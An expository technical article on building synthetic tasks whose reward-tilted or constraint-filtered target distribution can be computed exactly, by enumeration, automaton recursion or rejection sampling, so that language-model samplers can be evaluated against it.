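# Testing text samplers on synthetic tasks whose reward-tilted target distribution is known exactly

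## What a reward-tilted target is and why an exact one is useful

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Its users often want a slightly different distribution, such as one that includes only text that passes a proof checker, or one that gives more weight to text that a reward model (a second network trained to score outputs) scores highly. A reward-tilted target is the distribution we get by multiplying the model's probability for each text by a weight that grows with the reward, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, point out that many practical tasks amount to sampling from such a target, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, automated searches for harmful outputs, and filling gaps in a text.

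Sampling text from the target is much harder than writing the target down, and so is checking whether a method samples from it correctly. Researchers therefore build synthetic tasks that are small or structured enough that they can compute the target or sample from it exactly.

### The probability of a whole sequence

Most language models write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the prompt and the tokens so far. Multiplying the steps gives the probability of the whole sequence y of length T:

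p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(y_T | y₁, …, y_T−1)

The base model p gives a sequence y the probability p(y), which is the product of the probabilities of its steps. For example, a three-token answer whose steps have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01. Each sequence finishes with an end token, which also counts as a step. The prompt is fixed, so the notation omits it. Anyone who can run the model can compute p(y) for a given y and sample from p by generating text as usual.

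### The tilt and the target

A tilt τ(y) is a non-negative weight on a finished sequence. The target is

p*(y) = p(y)τ(y)/Z, where Z = Σ p(y)τ(y), summed over all sequences.

The normalizing constant Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The usual tilt is exp(r(y)/β), where r is the reward and β is a positive number called the temperature. This temperature is separate from the decoding temperature, which flattens or sharpens each next-token distribution. A smaller β gives the reward more influence. At β = 0.5, one extra point of reward multiplies a text's weight by e², about 7.4.

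Often the requirement is binary, such as whether the text contains the word. Then τ is 1 for valid text and 0 otherwise, and Z is the probability that a sample from the base model is valid. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this target the filtered model. It is the base model conditioned on validity, so valid texts keep their relative probabilities.

Dymetman's toy case has five possible outputs, with base probabilities (0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25). The first three are valid, and their probabilities sum to Z = 0.5. Dividing those three by Z and setting the other two to zero gives the filtered model (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0).

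A softer tilt uses reward 1 for valid outputs, reward 0 for invalid ones, and β = 0.5. Then Z = 0.5 × e² + 0.5 × 1 ≈ 4.19, and the target is roughly (0.18, 0.39, 0.32, 0.06, 0.06). Valid outputs have about 88% of the mass, and invalid ones have the rest. As β approaches zero, this target converges to the filtered model.

### Why KL-penalized training aims at this target

Suppose someone trains a model q to maximize expected reward and nothing else. The best q puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring sequence, as Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, explains. If several sequences tie for the top score, the objective has no preference among the ways of dividing the mass between them. The standard remedy is a penalty for drifting from the base model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q || p), which is the average of log(q(y)/p(y))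 over text drawn from q. The penalized objective is

J(q) = E_q[r(y)] − β KL(q || p).

Its link to the target takes a few lines. Start from the divergence between q and p*, and substitute p*(y) = p(y)exp(r(y)/β)/Z:

KL(q || p*) = E_q[log q(y) − log p(y) − r(y)/β + log Z]

= KL(q || p) − E_q[r(y)]/β + log Z

= log Z − J(q)/β.

Rearranging gives J(q) = β[log Z − KL(q || p*)]. Since Z does not depend on q, raising J is equivalent to lowering KL(q || p*), and the unique best q over all distributions is p*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The tilted form comes from the objective and, as Tan and Hong (2025) stress in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, does not depend on the particular training algorithm.

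In the five-outcome case with β = 0.5, the maximum score is β log Z ≈ 0.717, and only the soft target reaches it. The filtered model produces only valid outputs but scores 0.653, because its extra reward over the soft target is smaller than its extra penalty for departing from the base model. The base model scores 0.5. A sampler that always returns the second outcome earns full reward but scores 0.243.

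### From whole sequences to next tokens

The target is defined over finished sequences, but a model has to choose its first token before the rest exists. The value function V* extends the tilt to prefixes, the beginnings of sequences. V*(prefix) is the expected tilt of the finished sequence when the base model writes the remainder. With a yes-or-no constraint, this is the probability that the base model, continuing from the prefix, produces valid text. For the empty prefix, V* equals Z.

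Adding up p* over every completion of a prefix gives p(prefix)V*(prefix)/Z. Do the same for that prefix followed by a token v, divide the second result by the first, and Z cancels:

p*(v | prefix) = p(v | prefix) × V*(prefix, v)/V*(prefix)

So the target's next-token probability is the base model's, multiplied by the factor by which v improves or worsens the prospects. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for any tilt. For yes-or-no constraints, *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) identifies it as a discrete version of Doob's h-transform, a classical way of conditioning a random process on a later event. Zhao and colleagues derive the same function and call it the optimal twist.

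For example, suppose the five outcomes are two-token strings. Outcomes 1 and 4 begin with the token A, and the other three begin with B. The base model starts with A 35% of the time. It reaches valid text with probability 0.10/0.35 (about 0.29) after A and 0.40/0.65 (about 0.62) after B. The formula gives A a target probability of 0.35 × (0.10/0.35)/0.50 = 0.20. This matches the filtered model, in which outcome 1 is the only valid string starting with A and has probability 0.20.

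### Measuring the distance to the target

A sampler q is any procedure that produces text meant to follow p*. Three measures of its distance from the target recur.

Forward KL, KL(p* || q), is the average of log(p*(y)/q(y)) over text drawn from the target. It grows when q rarely produces text that the target produces often, and it is infinite if q never produces that text. Reverse KL, KL(q || p*), is the average of log(q(y)/p*(y)) over the sampler's own text, so it grows when the sampler often produces text that is unlikely under the target. Total variation is half the summed absolute difference between the two distributions. It ranges from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they have no text in common.

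The table scores four samplers on the five-outcome case. The first is the unchanged base model, and the second always returns outcome 2. The other two are Dymetman's. The leaky sampler, with probabilities (0.186, 0.409, 0.335, 0.028, 0.042), mostly follows the filtered model but returns some invalid outputs. The lopsided sampler has probabilities (0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01). The hit rate is the share of outputs that are valid.

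| Sampler | Hit rate | Forward KL, filtered model | Reverse KL, filtered model | Total variation, filtered model | Reverse KL, soft target (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.69 | infinite | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Outcome 2 only | 1.00 | infinite | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Leaky | 0.93 | 0.07 | infinite | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Lopsided | 0.98 | 0.91 | infinite | 0.54 | 0.70 |

The base model can produce everything the filtered model produces, so its forward KL is moderate, but the filtered model rules out half of the base model's text. The one-outcome sampler produces only valid text, so its reverse KL is finite, but dropping the other two valid outputs increases its forward KL. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) describes forward KL as mass-covering and reverse KL as mode-seeking, after the kind of model that training tends to produce when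 it minimizes each one.

The infinities in the fourth column make reverse KL hard to use. An ordinary language model gives some probability to every sequence, so its reverse KL to a filtered model is always infinite, however good the model is. It becomes usable against a soft target, or if one compares only the sampler's valid outputs with the filtered model, as *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) does.

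The last two rows matter most for judging samplers. The lopsided sampler has the higher hit rate, 0.98 to 0.93, but it puts 88% of its mass on an output that should get 36%, and its total variation distance from the target is nearly eight times as large. Once β falls below about 0.064, the lopsided sampler also scores higher on the KL-penalized objective, which is one way trained samplers collapse onto a few outputs.

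### The main families of samplers

Rejection sampling draws complete texts from the base model and keeps the valid ones. (For a graded tilt, it keeps each text with probability proportional to τ.) The texts it keeps follow the target distribution exactly, but getting each valid text takes 1/Z draws on average.

Masked decoding generates text token by token and forbids any token that would make the constraint impossible to meet. It is fast and its output is always valid, but Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *The Parser Already Knows* that it doesn't account for how likely each permitted token is to lead to valid text. In the two-token example, it would start with A 35% of the time instead of the target 20%.

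Value-guided decoding restores that missing factor by using the next-token formula with an estimate of V*. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2026) observe in *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* that sampling with exact values takes time linear in the length of the text. In practice, the values come from a learned approximation.

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) extends many partial texts, called particles, in parallel, and repeatedly copies the promising ones and drops the others. An estimate of V* can be used to score how promising each particle is.

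Markov chain methods repeatedly revise a text, using a chain whose long-run distribution is the target. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) uses the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which accepts or rejects each proposed change using a ratio in which Z cancels. Rohatgi and colleagues use a chain that sometimes erases the last token and tries again.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights so that ordinary sampling approximately follows the target distribution. KL-penalized reinforcement learning, for example, minimizes the reverse KL divergence to the target. Kruszewski and colleagues instead set the filtered model as an explicit target and train toward it with divergences that range between forward and reverse KL.

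### Why reward and fluency cannot settle the matter

For ordinary text, the sum that defines Z is too large to compute, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵⁰ sequences of fifty tokens. Under a yes-or-no constraint, Z is the probability that the base model produces valid text, so a few thousand draws will estimate it if valid text is reasonably common. If only one draw in 100,000 is valid, the estimate needs many more draws. Exponentiated rewards can be worse, because a handful of very rare, very high-scoring sequences may make up most of the sum, and nothing in a sample that misses them shows that they are missing. The value function is similarly hard to compute at every prefix, since V*(prefix) is a sum of the same kind over all continuations.

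GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that we can compute the ratio of two outputs' target probabilities exactly without knowing Z, because Z cancels. We can also rank two samplers without Z if we can compute their output probabilities, since the identity for J implies that the one with the higher J is closer to the target in reverse KL. But the ranking doesn't show how far either sampler is from the target. In the five-outcome case, a score of J = 0.65 is close to perfect, but we can tell only if we know that the maximum is 0.717. Estimating forward KL requires samples from the target as well as log Z.

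People usually report reward and fluency instead, but these can rank a worse sampler above a better one. If fluency is the average log-probability of a sampler's outputs under the base model, the sampler that always returns outcome 2 scores −1.51 and the filtered model scores −1.74. Both always produce valid outputs, so their rewards are equal, and the collapsed sampler scores higher on reward plus fluency than the distribution it was supposed to match.

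Adding a diversity score does not fix the comparison, because the right amount of diversity depends on the target. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the target itself can be narrow. At β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.01 between two equally fluent outputs makes one about 22,000 times as likely as the other. A sampler that repeats itself at this β may be following the objective correctly, in which case any fault lies in the choice of β. Korbak distinguishes picking the wrong target from failing to reach the one picked, and telling which has happened requires knowing the target distribution.

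Few studies have checked whether a sampler's outputs follow the target distribution. Xun and colleagues reviewed earlier samplers and found that some were judged mainly by downstream results such as task accuracy. Others were judged by estimates of their divergence from the target, but these estimates were based on the sampler's own outputs, which can miss regions the sampler seldom visits.

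## Computing the target by listing every sequence or by recursion

Computing the target exactly requires Z, and sampling from it token by token also requires V* at every prefix. The task designer can make these sums computable by keeping the number of sequences small enough to list them all. If there are too many to list, the designer can instead choose a base model and a constraint with so little memory that many prefixes share the same V*.

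### Listing

For a vocabulary of |V| tokens and a length T, a program can compute the target p* by listing all |V|^T sequences. It scores each sequence with the base model to get p(y), multiplies by τ(y), adds the products to get Z, and divides each product by Z. It can then draw exact samples by picking each sequence with its probability under p*. The same products also give V*, whose value at any prefix is the sum of p(y)τ(y) over the sequences that begin with that prefix, divided by p(prefix). If sequences may end early, the list must include the shorter ones with their end tokens.

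Listing works with any base model, from a coin flip to a transformer (the neural network behind most current language models), and with any reward, including a learned reward model. Its only limit is the number of sequences, which grows fast with length and vocabulary size. Three tokens and length three give 27 sequences, the size Dymetman chose for a training experiment with a bigram model (one that predicts each token from the one before it). There are about a million binary strings of length 20, which is manageable, but over a billion of length 30. A 150,000-token vocabulary already gives 2.25 × 10¹⁰ sequences at length two. Listing the outputs of a real language model therefore requires restricting it to a handful of tokens and rescaling their probabilities. The restricted model is then the base model of the test.

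### Recursion

The recursion needs a base model with finitely many states. The simplest is a Markov chain, in which the next token depends only on the last one, so the last token is the state. The constraint must be expressed as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads one token at a time, updates its state after each, and accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. For the constraint "contains 11", three states are enough: A (no 11 so far, and the string doesn't end in 1), B (no 11 so far, but the string ends in 1), and C (the string contains 11), which is the accepting state.

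Write s for the state of the base model, q for the state of the automaton, and t for the number of tokens written so far. After a further token v, the states become s′ and q′. All prefixes that lead to the same pair (s, q) at the same t have the same prospects, so one table entry serves for all of them:

V*(T, s, q) = 1 if q is accepting, and 0 otherwise

V*(t, s, q) = Σ p(v | s) × V*(t+1, s′, q′), summed over all tokens v

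A program fills in the table from t = T back to t = 0, where the entry for the starting pair is Z. To draw an exact sample, it then runs forwards and chooses token v with probability

p(v | s) × V*(t+1, s′, q′) / V*(t, s, q)

This is the target's next-token formula, with V* looked up instead of estimated.

The backward pass takes one multiplication for each combination of step, chain state, automaton state and next token. For a Markov chain and an automaton with |Q| states, that is at most T × |Q| × |V|² multiplications. With binary strings of length 30 and an automaton of 15 states, the total is at most 1,800, whereas listing every string would produce more than a billion.

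Computer scientists call this method belief propagation. *Attractive and Repulsive Pattern Control in Sequence Generation* (2026) credits Papadopoulos, Pachet, Roy and Sakellariou with applying it to Markov sequences under automaton constraints. Much of the later work comes from computer music, where the tokens are notes.

### One example worked both ways

Consider binary strings of length 3. The first token is 0 or 1 with equal probability, each later token repeats the last with probability 0.8, and the string has to contain 11. Listing gives eight rows:

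| String | Base probability | Contains 11 | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.32 | no | 0 |
| 001 | 0.08 | no | 0 |
| 010 | 0.02 | no | 0 |
| 011 | 0.08 | yes | 1/6 |
| 100 | 0.08 | no | 0 |
| 101 | 0.02 | no | 0 |
| 110 | 0.08 | yes | 1/6 |
| 111 | 0.32 | yes | 2/3 |

The valid rows add up to Z = 0.48, and dividing them by 0.48 gives the last column.

The recursion starts from the end. After three tokens, the value is 1 in state C and 0 elsewhere. Working back from there:

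| Tokens written | Last token | Automaton state | V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | C | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | B | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | A | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | B | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | A | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 |
| 0 | none | A | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.48 |

The last entry matches the Z from listing. Sampling forwards, the first token is 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.8/0.48 = 5/6. The second token must then also be 1, since 10 cannot lead to 11 with only one token left, and the third is 1 with probability 0.8. So 111 has probability 5/6 × 0.8 = 2/3 and 110 has probability 1/6. If the first token is 0, the other two must be 1s, so 011 has the remaining probability of 1/6.

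### Graded rewards, and what theorists do with them

The recursion also handles a graded reward if the reward is a sum of terms that each depend on two neighbouring tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) work this out for Markov sources in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*. The program starts from a value of 1 for every final state and works backwards as before, but multiplies each step's probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward for that step. The result is the expected tilt from the remaining steps. Multiplying it by the tilt from the prefix gives V*.

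Suppose the three-token chain earns one point for each adjacent pair 11, with β = 1. After two tokens, the expected future tilt is 1 if the last token is 0, and 0.2 + 0.8e ≈ 2.37 if it is 1. After one token, the corresponding values are about 1.27 and 5.36, so Z is about 3.32. The target repeats a 1 with probability 0.963 at the second token and 0.916 at the third, while the base model uses 0.8 at both. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that, in general, the target is also a Markov chain, but its transition probabilities depend on how many tokens are left. In a long sequence, this dependence fades as the number of remaining tokens grows.

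These simple sources let theorists compare the target with best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. Yang (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, assumed independent tokens and a linear reward, and showed that the KL between best-of-n and the target, divided by sequence length, goes to zero as sequences get longer. The total KL can still grow. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to Markov sources. The number of draws has to grow exponentially with length. If the target's KL from the base model is 0.1 nats per token (a nat is the unit of KL with natural logarithms), outputs of 100 tokens need about 22,000 draws each. For single-token outputs, Balasundaram and Rameshwar find that best-of-n matches the target exactly only when the reward follows a particular continuous distribution, which is impossible with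 a finite vocabulary.

### Brackets and other grammars

A finite automaton cannot check balanced brackets of arbitrary depth. With one type of bracket and a fixed length, it is enough to count the open brackets, which a small automaton can do. With two types, as in ([]), the checker must also remember the order in which the brackets opened. That takes a stack, and an automaton with one state for each possible stack needs exponentially many states as depth grows.

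Scribner, Vergari and Belle (2026) avoid this blow-up in *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* by using the fact that a stack can only empty from the top. To empty a stack with symbol v above a remainder W in n tokens, the string must first remove v in some number u of tokens, then empty W in the other n − u. So the program only tabulates the probability of removing each single symbol in each number of tokens, and combines those entries for taller stacks. For independent tokens, building the table takes time proportional to the cube of the length, multiplied by factors for the size of the automaton. The method covers any grammar that a deterministic automaton with a stack can check, including the formal syntax of languages such as JSON and SQL.

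An older method by Rivaud and Pachet (2017), in *Sampling Markov Models under Constraints*, computes the probability that a given grammar symbol generates each span of a Markov sequence, building long spans from pairs of shorter ones. It also takes time cubic in the sequence length, but it requires an unambiguous grammar, in which each string has exactly one parse tree. Rivaud and Pachet prove that the problem is #P-complete for ambiguous grammars, which makes it as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a logical formula. This is true even for grammars as weak as a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible moves for the same token.

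Adding up the routes through a nondeterministic automaton can count the same string more than once. In the worked example, an automaton for "contains 11" could guess where the 11 begins and then check the guess. It would accept 111 by two routes and the other two strings by one. A program that adds up routes would then give 111 a weight of 0.64 instead of 0.32, compute Z = 0.80, and assign 111 a target probability of 0.8 instead of 2/3. This error is easy to miss because every sample is still valid. Converting to a deterministic automaton first removes the error, though it can greatly increase the number of states.

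Balanced brackets are also convenient for testing training methods, because the Catalan numbers give the exact number of valid strings. In *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets*, Malek, Sharma and Lahlou (2025) tested generative flow networks, which learn to build an object step by step with a probability proportional to its reward. They used strings of 16 to 48 bits, with 0 for an opening bracket and 1 for a closing one, and drew 16,000 strings from each trained network. At length 24 there are 208,012 balanced strings. If they are equally likely, a perfect sampler would return about 15,400 different ones in 16,000 draws, and ordinary training produced 15,309. At length 48 almost every draw from a perfect sampler would be new, but ordinary training produced only 54 different strings. The paper's own method, which adds a second network to look for poorly learned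 strings, produced 7,770 at length 24 and 7,553 at length 48. The length-48 result is a large improvement, but both figures are only about half of what a perfect sampler would return, which we couldn't tell without the exact count.

### Why recursion fails for a transformer

The recursion is exact only if s contains everything the base model uses to predict the next token. *Exact Regular-Constrained Variable-Order Markov Generation via Sparse Context-State Belief Propagation* (Pachet, 2026) gives an example where s contains too little. The base model predicts from the last two symbols. After the prefix (0, 1), it continues with 2 or 3, with probabilities 10/21 and 11/21, and the constraint requires the symbol after that to be 4. A 4 is certain after (1, 2) but has probability 1/11 after (1, 3), so the target probabilities of 2 and 3 are 10/11 and 1/11. Elsewhere in the training data, however,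 3 is usually followed by 4 and 2 hardly ever is. A recursion that keeps only the last symbol merges these contexts and gives 3 a probability of 0.991. Ignoring the future values altogether would give 11/21, which is closer to the correct 1/11.

When a model depends on the previous K symbols, those K symbols can be treated as the state. This gives |V|^K possible states, but Pachet keeps only contexts that occur in the training data. With the 25 pitches of Bach's Prelude in C and K = 6, the model stores 3,587 of the 244 million possible contexts.

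No such recursion works for a transformer, because its prediction depends on the entire prefix. Two different prefixes generally give different distributions over what comes next, even if their last hundred tokens match, so they can't share a table entry and the recursion ends up listing every sequence. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of computing the probability that a text ends in the word "love", which takes a single lookup if tokens are independent but a sum over roughly |V|^T sequences for an autoregressive model.

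Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, show that a general shortcut for computing Z is unlikely to exist. They construct a model that generates m random bits, which assign true or false to the variables of a logical formula. The model then ends the text immediately if the assignment satisfies the formula, and after one more token if it doesn't. Each step is easy to compute, but the probability that the text has exactly m + 1 tokens, counting the end token, equals the share of assignments that satisfy the formula. Computing Z for the constraint "has length m + 1" is therefore #P-hard. An automaton can easily check that constraint, so the difficulty comes from the base model. The proof concerns the worst case, and Z may be easier to compute for a particular transformer and constraint, but a test designer cannot count on that.

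Some targets cannot be matched by a trained model, even with unlimited training data. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) describes a filtered model that outputs a logic problem followed by a correct solution. An autoregressive model with exactly those outputs would have to give every solvable problem some probability and every unsolvable one none. If it could compute its next-token probabilities in polynomial time, it could also decide solvability in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = NP.

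### Hidden Markov models as stand-ins

A hidden Markov model (HMM) moves between a fixed number of unobserved states and produces a token from each. It is more expressive than a Markov chain over tokens because a hidden state can carry information from far back. The recursion still works if it runs over pairs of hidden state and automaton state. Since the hidden state is unknown, the program averages the table entries over the possible hidden states, weighted by their probability given the prefix. If the HMM is the base model, the recursion gives exact values of Z and V* and exact samples.

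Most published work instead fits an HMM to imitate a neural language model and uses the HMM's completion probabilities as the value estimates in value-guided decoding. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (2023) did this to require that certain words, or one of several alternatives, appear in the text. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024) extended the method to requirements expressed as finite automata, and *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) adds the same kind of estimate to masked decoding.

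*Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) proves that every sequence its method returns meets the constraint, no matter how inaccurate the estimated completion probabilities are. Those estimates can be poor. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) reports that an HMM fitted to GPT2-large, an older OpenAI model, failed to capture how continuations depend on the prefix. So although an HMM makes a good base model for a test, one used to approximate another model is itself a sampler that needs testing.

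### The motif tasks of 2019

Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019) built an early task of this kind in *Global Autoregressive Models for Data-Efficient Sequence Learning*. They kept only the random 30-bit strings that contained a fixed substring, or motif, of 10 to 14 bits. Between about 0.1% and 1% of all strings qualify. With an automaton that tracks progress through the motif, one can generate any amount of training data and compute the target's exact entropy by another recursion.

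The entropy is the lowest cross-entropy any model can reach on the task, so a model's cross-entropy minus the entropy is its forward KL from the target. For the motif 10001011111000, the entropy can be checked by hand. The motif fits in 17 positions in a 30-bit string and leaves 16 bits free, which gives 17 × 2¹⁶ strings, but this counts the 472 strings that contain the motif twice two times each. Subtracting 472 leaves 1,113,640 distinct strings, all equally likely, so the entropy is log(1,113,640) ≈ 13.92 nats. Dividing by 31 tokens (30 bits and an end token) gives 0.449 nats per token, the value that Parshakova and colleagues report.

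Their models had to learn the distribution from examples. They first trained a recurrent network on 5,000 valid strings, and it produced the motif 4.5% of the time. They then learned a tilt for that network, using features such as "contains the motif" along with irrelevant ones, and trained a second network on samples from the tilted distribution. The second network produced the motif 95.9% of the time. Cross-entropy fell from 0.56 nats per token for the first network to 0.47 for the second, which lowers the forward KL from about 3.4 nats per string to about 0.7. With 20,000 training strings, the first network did just as well without the tilt.

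A follow-up paper, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman, 2019), used the motif task to test a training method that needs no samples from the target. The method draws strings from another model and weights each by the ratio of its unnormalized target probability to its probability under that model. The results came within 2% of those from training on exact samples. With 500 training strings, the final model's cross-entropy was still 18% above the entropy. The final model matched the tilted distribution almost perfectly, so most of this gap came from the tilt, which had been learned from so few examples. A version that drew strings from the model being trained had trouble converging.

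### Choosing the base model, the constraint and the reward

The motif tasks have a uniform base model, and so do bracket tasks that give all valid strings the same weight. This makes the target easy to describe, but it also means that a sampler can ignore the base model, pick valid strings uniformly at random, and still pass perfectly. In the worked example, such a sampler returns 011, 110 and 111 a third of the time each, at a total variation distance of 1/3 from the correct target. Testing whether a sampler preserves the base model's relative probabilities among valid texts therefore requires an uneven base model.

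Constraints differ in how much they require a sampler to look ahead. If tokens are independent and each position has its own list of allowed tokens, every allowed token has the same V*. Masked decoding is then exact, so the task does not test lookahead. A motif that may appear anywhere, or a required final token under a Markov base model, makes early choices matter. Requiring distant tokens to be equal is harder still. Rivaud and Pachet show that this requirement makes exact sampling under a Markov source #P-complete in general, though sampling stays tractable for some patterns, such as palindromes and repeated sections. A designer can use those patterns to test long-range dependence with an exact target.

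With a hard constraint, the hit rate shows whether a sampler produces invalid text. A graded reward tests whether the sampler puts the right proportion of its outputs at each reward level for a given β. The recursion works only if the reward splits into per-step terms that depend on the current states. A neural reward model doesn't split this way, so its target has to be computed by listing every sequence.

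Rarer valid strings are harder to find. Each extra bit in a motif roughly halves Z, so a designer can raise the difficulty gradually. Brackets are less useful for this because, under a uniform base model, the share of balanced strings falls only from 2.2% at length 16 to 0.46% at length 48. Rare targets test whether a training method can discover strings it has hardly ever produced. In a demonstration by Malek and colleagues, a chain of 100 states had high rewards only at its two ends, and standard training took about 190,000 attempts to find the far end.

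The recursion works just as well when sequences that satisfy the constraints are too rare to find by sampling. Pachet asked for 32-note melodies that end on C and copy no five-note run from the Bach prelude. Under a base model with a maximum context of two notes, the probability Z that a draw meets these constraints is 3.2 × 10⁻⁹, so rejection sampling would need about 300 million draws per melody. With a maximum context of three or more notes, Z is exactly zero, so the target distribution is undefined.

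### Checks before use

An error in the target will pass for an error in the sampler, so a few checks are worth running first.

- Add up the base model's probabilities over all listed sequences. A sum below one usually means that the list leaves out sequences that end early or run past the maximum length. The target's probabilities must also sum to one, and so must its next-token probabilities at every reachable state.
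- Compare listing with recursion on a small case. Pachet did this with a constraint that forbids the pair 2, 2 and allows thirteen strings, and both methods gave Z = 0.684766214178. This check catches ambiguous automata and states that omit part of the base model's memory.
- Make sure that Z is above zero for every length and constraint in the test.
- Draw exact samples and compare their frequencies with known probabilities. In the worked example, 10,000 samples should begin with 1 about 83.3% of the time, give or take 0.4 points. Pachet's 20,000 samples had a total variation of 0.009 from the thirteen-string target, about what chance alone produces at that sample size.
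- If the base model is a neural network trained on strings from a known source, compute the target from the network's own probabilities. The network never matches its source perfectly, and a target computed from the source would count that mismatch against the sampler.

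## Getting exact samples when the base is a pretrained language model

Recursion doesn't work for a pretrained network, and listing every possible text becomes impossible after a token or two. A task designer can still get exact samples by rejection sampling, as long as a program can check validity and valid text is not too rare. Designers usually choose a word constraint, which requires the text to contain a particular word.

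In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) set tasks of this kind over GPT-2, using nine words that range from common ("US") to rare ("Wikileaks"). For any text y, the model gives p(y) and a string search gives τ(y), so the only unknown is Z, which is the same for every text. We therefore know the exact ratio of any two valid texts' target probabilities.

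We can't get the probability of a text from ratios alone, though, and Khalifa and colleagues point out that even if we knew Z, we still wouldn't know how to draw samples. Rejection sampling gives us both samples and an estimate of Z.

### Drawing and counting

1. Fix the base model, the prompt, the maximum length and the sampling settings, and write the constraint as code that runs on the finished text.
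2. Choose a number n in advance, draw n texts from the base model and save their token sequences.
3. Run the check on every text and keep the k valid ones.
4. Estimate Z as k/n. Its standard error is √(Z(1 − Z)/n).

The kept texts are exact samples from the target distribution. A draw is a given valid text y with probability p(y), and it is valid with probability Z, so a kept text is y with probability p(y)/Z, which is y's target probability.

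When valid text is rare, the relative error of the estimate of Z is about 1/√k, where k is the number of valid texts drawn. With 500 valid texts, the error is about 4.5%. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that only 2 of 500 outputs from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct satisfied the grammar. That gives an estimate of 0.4% for Z, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 1.4%. If none of n draws is valid, we can say with 95% confidence only that Z is below about 3/n.

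Fixing n in advance matters. If you stop at the second valid text, k/n overestimates Z by a factor of about two on average. The overestimate is only 0.2% if you stop at the 500th.

### What the samples cost

The table gives the average number of draws for some of the words Khalifa and colleagues used, with the frequencies they list for GPT-2. The last row is a hypothetical rarer constraint.

| Constraint | Z | Draws per exact sample | Draws for 500 samples |
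|---|---|---|---|
| "US" | 7 × 10⁻³ | 143 | 71,000 |
| "Canada" | 2 × 10⁻³ | 500 | 250,000 |
| "Paris" | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,000 | 1 million |
| "amusing" | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 17,000 | 8.3 million |
| Rarer constraint | 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 | 50 million |

These are averages, and the number of draws needed for any one sample varies a lot. At Z = 10⁻⁵, one sample in twenty takes more than 300,000 draws.

In 2020, Khalifa and colleagues needed about 48 hours to draw a million texts from the smallest GPT-2. At that speed, 50 million would take 100 days. Xun and colleagues drew 50 million responses for each of their prompts, using a small model and a limit of 50 tokens. They reused these responses to check for seven different behaviors. Adding another constraint only requires running the checker again on the existing responses.

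*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes an exact sampler that needs fewer draws. It avoids texts that have already failed and prefixes that it has found cannot lead to a valid text. This suits grammars, where one wrong symbol can make every continuation invalid. It should help much less when the text must contain a given word, because almost any prefix can still lead to that word until the last few tokens.

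For a graded tilt, rejection sampling needs an upper bound M on τ to keep each text with probability τ(y)/M. In one task, Zhao and colleagues used a classifier's probability that a story is toxic as the tilt, so M is 1. They also tried raising that probability to the tenth power, and had no exact samples for that target. The bound is still 1, but rejection sampling would keep a story rated 0.5 by the classifier only once in 1,024 draws, and one rated 0.1 only once in ten billion.

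Exact sampling can also take little compute when the tilt is graded. Khalifa and colleagues wanted half of the biographies written by a GPT-2 model to be about women, up from 7.4%. The target closest to the base model gives each biography of a woman 12.5 times the weight of any other. We can sample it exactly by keeping every biography of a woman and a random 8% of the rest, which takes about seven draws per sample.

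### Why words make good test constraints

A string search can tell without error whether a text contains a word, whereas a sampler that scores well with a classifier may have learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

Sampling under a word constraint can be hard even though the constraint is easy to check. Texts that contain "trophy", an example from *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, tend to begin differently from other texts, so a good sampler has to choose its first words to suit a word that may come much later. A word constraint therefore poses the same lookahead problem as real applications, but with an error-free reward.

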